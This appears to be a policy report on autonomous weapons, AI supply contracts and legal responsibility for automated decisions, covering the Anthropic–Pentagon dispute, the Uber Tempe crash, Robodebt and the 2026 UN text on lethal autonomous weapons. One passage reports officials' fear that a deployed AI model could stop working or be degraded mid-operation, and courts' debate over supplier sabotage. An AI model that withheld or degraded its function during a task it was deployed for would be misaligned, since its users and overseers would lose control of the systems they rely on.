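China says it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, which is the natural reading, the munition in the trench would be acceptable as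 long as it had an abort button. Such a ban would require China to give up little, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful under Article 51, and few armies would want one that they could not stop.

France also rejects "fully" autonomous lethal weapons but accepts others. In an April 2021 opinion, its defence ethics committee objected to weapons that could change their own rules of operation and engage targets without any assessment by military command. It would accept "partially autonomous" weapons that identify and engage targets within limits set by commanders, subject to safeguards such as training, testing and legal review. A radar-hunting munition restricted to a fixed area and target type would probably count as partially autonomous, although the ICRC and the Pentagon call such a weapon autonomous.

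The three governments can therefore all say that they keep people in control, but they mean different things by it. American policy requires a demanding procedure for a broad class of weapons but bans none of them. China and France reject one class of weapons outright, though they define it so narrowly that it may include nothing either country plans to build.

### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon's response

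In 2026 the most restrictive American limit on autonomous weapons came from a supplier, Anthropic. Its terms did not let the military use Claude to monitor Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Neither American policy nor international law bans autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's restriction ruled out something the Pentagon could lawfully do.

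Anthropic did not object to such weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they might prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because of fundamental rights. The limit on weapons mainly concerned future uses, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

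The government's main argument was that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Officials also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive mission abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official took this as a warning sign. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch" (all from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal judgment).

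Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms, and it refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The war with Iran had begun a week earlier, and Claude was running inside Maven at the time.

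Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results conflict.

| Measure | Ruling | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk label under a 2018 supply-chain law | Appeals court in Washington upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |
| Risk label under a narrower procurement law | District court in San Francisco struck it down on 27 August | Set aside |
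| Trump's government-wide ban | Same district court blocked it | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Same district court blocked it | Blocked |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) notes that her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to turn a disagreement over terms into a campaign against the company's other business.

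The Washington majority read the 2018 law as covering any risk that someone might manipulate a product to deny its function. On that reading a good motive is no defence, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that, even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing a restriction the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would face the same threat.

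The Pentagon reasonably wanted to know that its software would work in the middle of an operation, but it could have met that need by buying from another supplier. Henderson's warning matters more for weapons policy, because a supplier that risks losing its other government business is less likely to insist on a safety limit. Anthropic filed its rehearing petition on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases. None of the judges had to decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough for them.

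OpenAI agreed to different terms, which it published at the end of February. They allow all lawful uses of its models but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause resembles Anthropic's limit but may prohibit very little, because Directive 3000.09 contains no general requirement of human control in this sense. As further protections, OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, which makes them hard to put inside a drone that has to work without a communications link, and that its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. The contract also cites the January 2023 version of the directive. OpenAI said that a later, looser version would not weaken its terms, though no court has tested that reading.

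The June presidential memorandum makes strict limits set by suppliers harder to keep. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Contracts are also a weak substitute for law because each covers only one supplier's product, the parties can renegotiate it in private, and a government can turn to a competitor.

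### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such joint statement.

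The Lima statement is a political promise that does not define control or provide a way to check compliance. Russia has made no comparable joint commitment. The United States and China can also keep the promise easily, because no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. It is harder to ensure that the leader gets reliable information. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If software sent a similar warning directly to a president with a few minutes to decide, the president would still formally control the decision, but no one in Petrov's role would have checked the warning first.

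The 2022 wording covers this better than the Lima statement because it includes actions that inform the decision. American rules issued alongside Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security used similar wording and prohibited agencies from removing the human in the loop for such actions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, so it is uncertain whether that prohibition still applies. The Senate committee's bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop AI from choosing the targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that.

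## Who can be held responsible when a decision goes wrong?

The law can often make an organisation pay when an automated decision harms a civilian, but the person closest to the machine tends to be the one punished. If a weapon strikes something its users did not expect it to, it may be impossible to hold anyone criminally responsible, because most war crimes require intent.

### Four parties to one refusal

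Suppose an outside company, the provider, built the model that scored the disability claimant. The provider made a missing medical form count as a warning sign. The agency, as deployer, chose to use the model on real claims. A manager set the cut-off and gave officials two minutes per case. An official reviewed the claim and signed the refusal, while the hospital's late form sat in another system.

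The claimant still has no income, but the provider, the agency, the manager and the official can each blame someone else, and their defences may all be true. The provider can say that it sold a score, and perhaps that its manual told users to check for late documents. The agency can say that it appointed reviewers, as the law requires. The manager can say that they never saw the claimant's file, and the official can say that they had no control over the model or the two minutes allowed for the review.

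One fair way to divide responsibility is by what each party knew and could have changed. The provider should answer for the rule about missing forms if it knew that hospitals often send them late. The manager should answer for a workload that left no time to read files. The official had the least power, though hers is the only name on the letter, and she should answer for any carelessness in the two minutes she had.

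### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

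Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. French investigators also listed training and the feedback from the controls among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. The rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus on the pilots, because they treat the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over.

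Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, and she writes about public perceptions, mainly American ones, more than legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard of the problem. The crumple zone therefore seems most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident that an operator could in principle have prevented, and mandatory review would give every decision such an operator.

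### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was on the loop, meaning her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez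 was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But they found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations with that braking on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that would have shown drivers looking away. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated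 vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*).

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and, as Jones Day (2019) notes, gave no further reasons. The case had come to her from the county where the crash happened, which had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU (2023). Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

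Vasquez was partly to blame, since she chose to watch television. But the investigators described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected it. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Vasquez's fault was also the easiest to prove, because a camera had filmed her face, while no comparable recording showed managers deciding that one operator was enough.

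### What a victim can claim

Companies are easier to hold liable under civil law, because some claims do not require proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, however careful they were. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

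The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard if the evidence is inside a model. But once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

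The directive also partly protects against the crumple zone. The manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if another person's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective program misses a tumour and a hurried radiologist agrees with it, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

The directive does little for the disability claimant because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, and victims could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems.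 The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The claimant can still appeal the refusal, sue under national law, or seek compensation under the GDPR if the agency broke it and she can prove damage.

In a closely watched US discrimination case, Derek Mobley says that screening tools from Workday, which supplies personnel software to employers, unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but in July 2024 a federal court in California held that it could be liable as the employers' "agent", according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The court reasoned that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. It refused to treat Workday as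 an employment agency because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

The judge also rejected what she called an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII*. Mobley alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. Such a claim suits automated decisions because he does not need to identify a person with a discriminatory motive.

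On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, allowed claims under California's employment law to continue because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also let one plaintiff's disability claim proceed and dismissed other parts of the case. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if everything they allege were true.

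### Robodebt

When a government deploys the system, responsibility can extend from a benefits office up to the Cabinet. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It spread the income in a person's tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. This average makes it look as though she hid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Unless she could explain the difference, the government claimed a debt from her.

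The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme and recovered about A$751 million, according to Beach's (2026) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, described the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal" (Information Age's *Crude and cruel*). It considered removing people from the process a key factor in the harm.

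In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that income averaging was lawful. In February 2015 ministers, including Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, received a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. In passages that Beach quotes, the Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had reversed. The scheme then continued for years, although a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

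The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, NACC (2026) found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it prepared the 2015 proposal, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading (Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026)). The two inquiries' findings are more compatible than they seem, because a minister can fail in his duty to ask questions without being corrupt.

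Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution based on these findings. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

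In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement under which the government would pay up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from 2021. The settled claims included misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know that an act is unlawful, or to be recklessly indifferent to that, and to know of or disregard the likely harm. The judge thought a trial would have depended largely on individual officials' states of mind. He considered it far easier to hold the state responsible for their actions, since they were its employees running its programme. Because the parties settled, no court tested the claims against the individuals.

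### From the operator to the state

A military decision passes through a longer chain. The table follows the loitering munition from the design of its target profile to its use.

| Who | What they decide | How they may escape liability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Launches the munition | Followed orders and aimed at a lawful type of target |
| Commander | Sets the area, time and type of target | Did not foresee this particular strike |
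| Weapons reviewer | Advises whether the munition is lawful, and under what conditions | Gave honest advice on the tests available, before a software update |
| Developer | Writes and tests the target profile | Worked years earlier and knew nothing of this attack |
| State | Buys the munition and sends it to war | Cannot go to prison and is immune in most foreign courts |

Developers have further protection in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor has a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Victims of a strike abroad would also struggle to find out which company wrote the software.

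Blame can fall on the person closest to the decision in the armed forces too. An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer, even though he had acted as the Army trained him. But philosophers have worried more about cases in which nobody deserves the blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A conventional machine follows rules that its manufacturer chose, so a failure results from a manufacturer's mistake or an operator's misuse. A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Neither the programmer nor the operator can then fully predict what it will do, so blaming them would be unjust. The machine cannot bear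 blame either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible in the traditional sense.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the army about the system's limits and they cannot control a machine built to make its own choices. Blaming the commander is fairer, but it becomes more arbitrary the more the machine decides for itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can kill on their own initiative but are not fully responsible for it. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong because a just war requires someone to be answerable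 for each death.

Both arguments depend on what a person must be able to predict. A dog owner who knows that her dog bites is responsible for letting it loose, even if she cannot know which visitor it will bite. In the same way, a commander can be responsible for a wrongful strike she could not foresee if she knew that her munition makes such strikes fairly often. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody knew of the danger and nobody was careless in failing to discover it. Such cases are rarer than Matthias suggests if the software stays fixed after thorough testing, and more common if it keeps changing.

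### Why a war crime is hard to prove

Criminal law leaves a wider gap, because it often requires more than knowledge of a risk. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read this as requiring near certainty.

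Suppose a munition designed to target armoured vehicles wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles to its target profile, and it kills a family in a van. A prosecutor would first have to show that the commander directed the attack against civilians, but she directed it at armoured vehicles. The prosecutor could argue instead that she knew the munition would hit civilians. The strength of that argument depends on how many civilian vehicles pass. If *n* pass and each match is independent, the chance of at least one wrongful match is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

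| Civilian vehicles in the area | Chance of at least one wrongful match | What an informed commander foresees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | A possible accident |
| 30 | 26% | A serious risk |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | A practical certainty |

Only the last launch clearly comes near the Article 30 standard, and only if the commander had seen the error rate and knew how busy the roads were. With 30 vehicles, she accepted a one-in-four chance of striking civilians, perhaps without good reason, but she did not know it would happen.

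The prosecutor might then turn to the crime of launching a disproportionate attack, which requires that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. She did not expect the strike on the van, so she did not weigh the harm it would cause.

Command responsibility looks more promising because it has a lower mental standard. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report the crimes. The crimes must also have resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

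But Article 28 requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. The munition cannot commit one, because the ICC tries only people, and the operator who launched it lacked intent for the same reasons as the commander. It therefore makes no difference that the commander should have known better, even if the same type of munition had hit a bus the week before and she launched it again unchanged. Article 28 would apply if an operator deliberately sent the munition into a market and the commander ignored the warning signs.

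Convicting a commander under Article 28 is difficult even when the forces are human. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had not properly assessed the measures he took and the limits on what he could do from another country.

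### Deployment, the state and recklessness

Many lawyers argue that the commander should answer for her choice to deploy the weapon. She chooses where and when to use it, as she would with artillery, and can be at fault for a bad choice without having predicted each impact. Military law can punish such fault without proof of a war crime, for instance as dereliction of duty, but the penalties may be light. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The argument for holding the commander responsible also fails if she took care but relied on test results that were wrong.

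A state is easier to hold responsible than an individual. Under Additional Protocol I and customary law, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so a victim's government can show that an attack broke the law without proving any individual's intent. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) for building on this responsibility so that states would pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when nobody had committed a crime.

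However, victims can seldom find a court that will hear their claims. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity, and a state's own courts often refuse claims about combat. A strike based on an honest and reasonable mistake may not even break the law of armed conflict. Governments sometimes pay victims' families without accepting legal liability. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. Such payments help families, but they are funded by taxpayers and do not establish who did wrong.

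Another proposal is to make recklessness sufficient for a war crime. There is a precedent from 2003, when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, the commander who accepted a 26% risk for a minor advantage might be guilty. That standard is also close to the test for misfeasance in the Robodebt case.

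Changing the Rome Statute would be slow, and it would not bind the United States, Russia, China or Israel, which are outside the treaty. National parliaments could act sooner. Recklessness still requires awareness of a risk, so a recklessness standard would not cover a commander who had seen only reassuring tests. Prosecutors might also charge the commander because her decision is the easiest to find, which would shift misplaced blame from the operator to her while the officials who approved poor tests escape.

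### What a workable chain needs

These remedies all depend on knowing who decided what. Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can name who approved the system, who set its limits or cut-off, who decided how many reviewers it needed, and who can switch it off. Each of these people should have the power to carry out their duty, because naming a reviewer who has two minutes per case only makes her easier to blame.

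The records should show what each person saw and when. For the benefits official, they should include the score and reasons on her screen, the documents she opened, the time she took and the version of the software. For an air strike, they should also include the age of the images and any warnings. Such records would show whether officials dismissed alerts before the strike on the school in Minab. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified a match.

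Managers' choices need to be recorded too, because logs that cover only the operator would repeat the imbalance in Tempe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions. It also recommended that officials record their reasons for leaving legal advice in draft, which would make it harder to quietly shelve an unwelcome opinion.

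The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. That is far too short for cases like Robodebt, where many of the documents about the scheme's origins in 2014 and 2015 became public only during the inquiry of 2022 and 2023.

Someone must also have a duty to examine the records. States already have to investigate suspected war crimes by their forces, but an unexpected strike may not look like a crime, so a government can decide there is nothing to investigate. It would be better to require an investigation after any strike on a person or object that the commander had not meant to attack. The UN draft text contains clauses on accountability, but armed forces could adopt this rule without waiting for a treaty. For civilian systems, the Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

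Investigators face a trade-off between learning the truth and punishing people. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, which helps the board concentrate on preventing the next accident. Australia's anti-corruption investigators obtained admissions that prosecutors cannot use. Separate safety and criminal inquiries, each gathering its own evidence, would reduce this problem but take more time and money.

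Victims also need access to the records, and Robodebt gives a rough idea of how much difference that can make. When the Robodebt victims settled in 2021, their lawyers lacked many of the documents about what officials had known. The Royal Commission later published thousands of these documents, and victims used them to challenge the settlement. The government then agreed to pay additional compensation of up to four times the original amount, partly to people the first settlement had left out.

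Armies will object that disclosing their records would reveal secrets to an enemy, and companies will say the same about competitors. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU left a court or an independent authority to decide what must be disclosed, and that approach could work for both.

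## What does the text agreed at the UN in September 2026 prohibit and require?

The text that governments agreed in Geneva on 4 September 2026 mainly forbids uses of fully autonomous weapons that are already illegal, and it calls for "control and human judgment" over the rest. It does not prohibit the weapons themselves. Several stricter clauses were dropped during the last week of talks.

The text is part of the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the group to formulate by consensus elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could therefore become part of a treaty or a political declaration, and for now they are not binding. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had joined the consensus, according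 to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had worked since 2024 from a "rolling text", a draft he revised between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording that the group had provisionally agreed on, with the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists later drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026.

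The table follows the main disputed clauses from December to the final report. It relies partly on a comparison of the June and final texts in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21.

| Clause | December 2025 | Summer 2026 drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Deleted |
| No making or transferring of LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Included | Deleted |
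| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Review of later changes to a weapon | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Only people may authorise major changes to mission parameters | Included | Included | Accounts conflict |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Included | Deleted |
| Use only against military objects | Included | Absent by July | Absent |
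| Order of the key words | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without intervention by a human operator.

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair stated for the record how the group understood this paragraph. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an automatic UN transcript. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

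A drone that can attack on its own is therefore a LAWS even if its user always flies it by hand. On this test, whether the Kargu-2 is a LAWS would depend on whether it can select and attack a person without an operator, which its manufacturer denies. Establishing which mode it was in when it reached Libya, which is disputed, would not settle the question.

The chair also explained that a weapon is a LAWS if a commander gives it a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and lets it select which ones to attack. The paragraph treats a "specific group of targets" differently. The chair said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation.

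If a commander finds a column of six tanks and sends a munition to attack it, the munition's use apparently falls outside the characterisation because she chose the group, even if software picks which of the six to hit. The Pentagon's directive similarly classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the specific group of targets.

This makes sense while the tanks are together in open country, but it is less convincing if they scatter into a village before the munition arrives, or if the formation is a platoon of soldiers and the software picks individuals from it. The chair's explanation does not settle how precisely people must identify a group or how long their identification stays valid.

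Earlier drafts differed in which systems they covered. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to cover systems that can "identify and/or select" targets and then engage them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By December 2025 a system had to identify, select and engage targets to be covered. The December text also required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final version requires only that they operate together.

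The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, doubts this in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A weather station that supplies data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might still count as operating together. In a network where different sensors and computers can find, check and strike a target, the components of the autonomous weapon could change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might then require states to review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

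Paragraph 25 does not cover software that only proposes targets. But if an army connected the same software to a launcher that could fire without approval, the combination would be a LAWS. The broad wording could thus cover an assembled system that a definition limited to single weapons would exclude.

### Which law applies, and what it forbids

The December draft stated that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use, and that it imposes duties on states and people, not on machines. The draft also repeated the Martens clause on humanity and public conscience. None of this was new, and the main argument was over whether the text should also refer to other law.

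The chair had proposed that states use LAWS only in accordance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Israel wanted the text to mention only humanitarian law. The United States suggested "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which several delegations accepted as a compromise, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. When he presented the adopted report, the chair described its standard as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. That standard can include some human rights law during a war, as Norway pointed out, but it doesn't cover a police force that uses the same weapon in peacetime.

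The December draft contained four prohibitions. The first covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. The second covered weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The third prohibited attacks on civilians. The fourth would have restrained states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully.

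The chair removed the fourth clause on 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations objected to "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Without this clause, the text does much less to stop an unlawful weapon before someone uses it.

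The agreed text omits the second prohibition. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel asked the group to keep only the requirement to limit a weapon's effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require foreseeing the weapon's own effects for its use to be lawful. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already confined LAWS to lawful uses. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

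If Austria is right, the deletion changes nobody's legal duties. But Israel's objection shows that states disagree about what those duties are. Suppose an army has tested a munition thoroughly in one town, and a commander launches it in another where the vehicles look different. She could say she relied on the best information she had. Under the deleted clause, a critic could have answered that she still could not anticipate what the munition would do there.

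The two remaining prohibitions apply to any weapon, from a rifle to a missile. States also disagree about how far the agreed wording binds them. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it accepted the word "must" only as a reflection of each state's existing obligations, not as proof of customary law.

### The fight over "human"

Many delegations originally wanted "meaningful human control", and Belgium reminded the group that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise. The chair proposed reversing the words to "control and human judgement", which made it unclear whether "human" still applied to "control".

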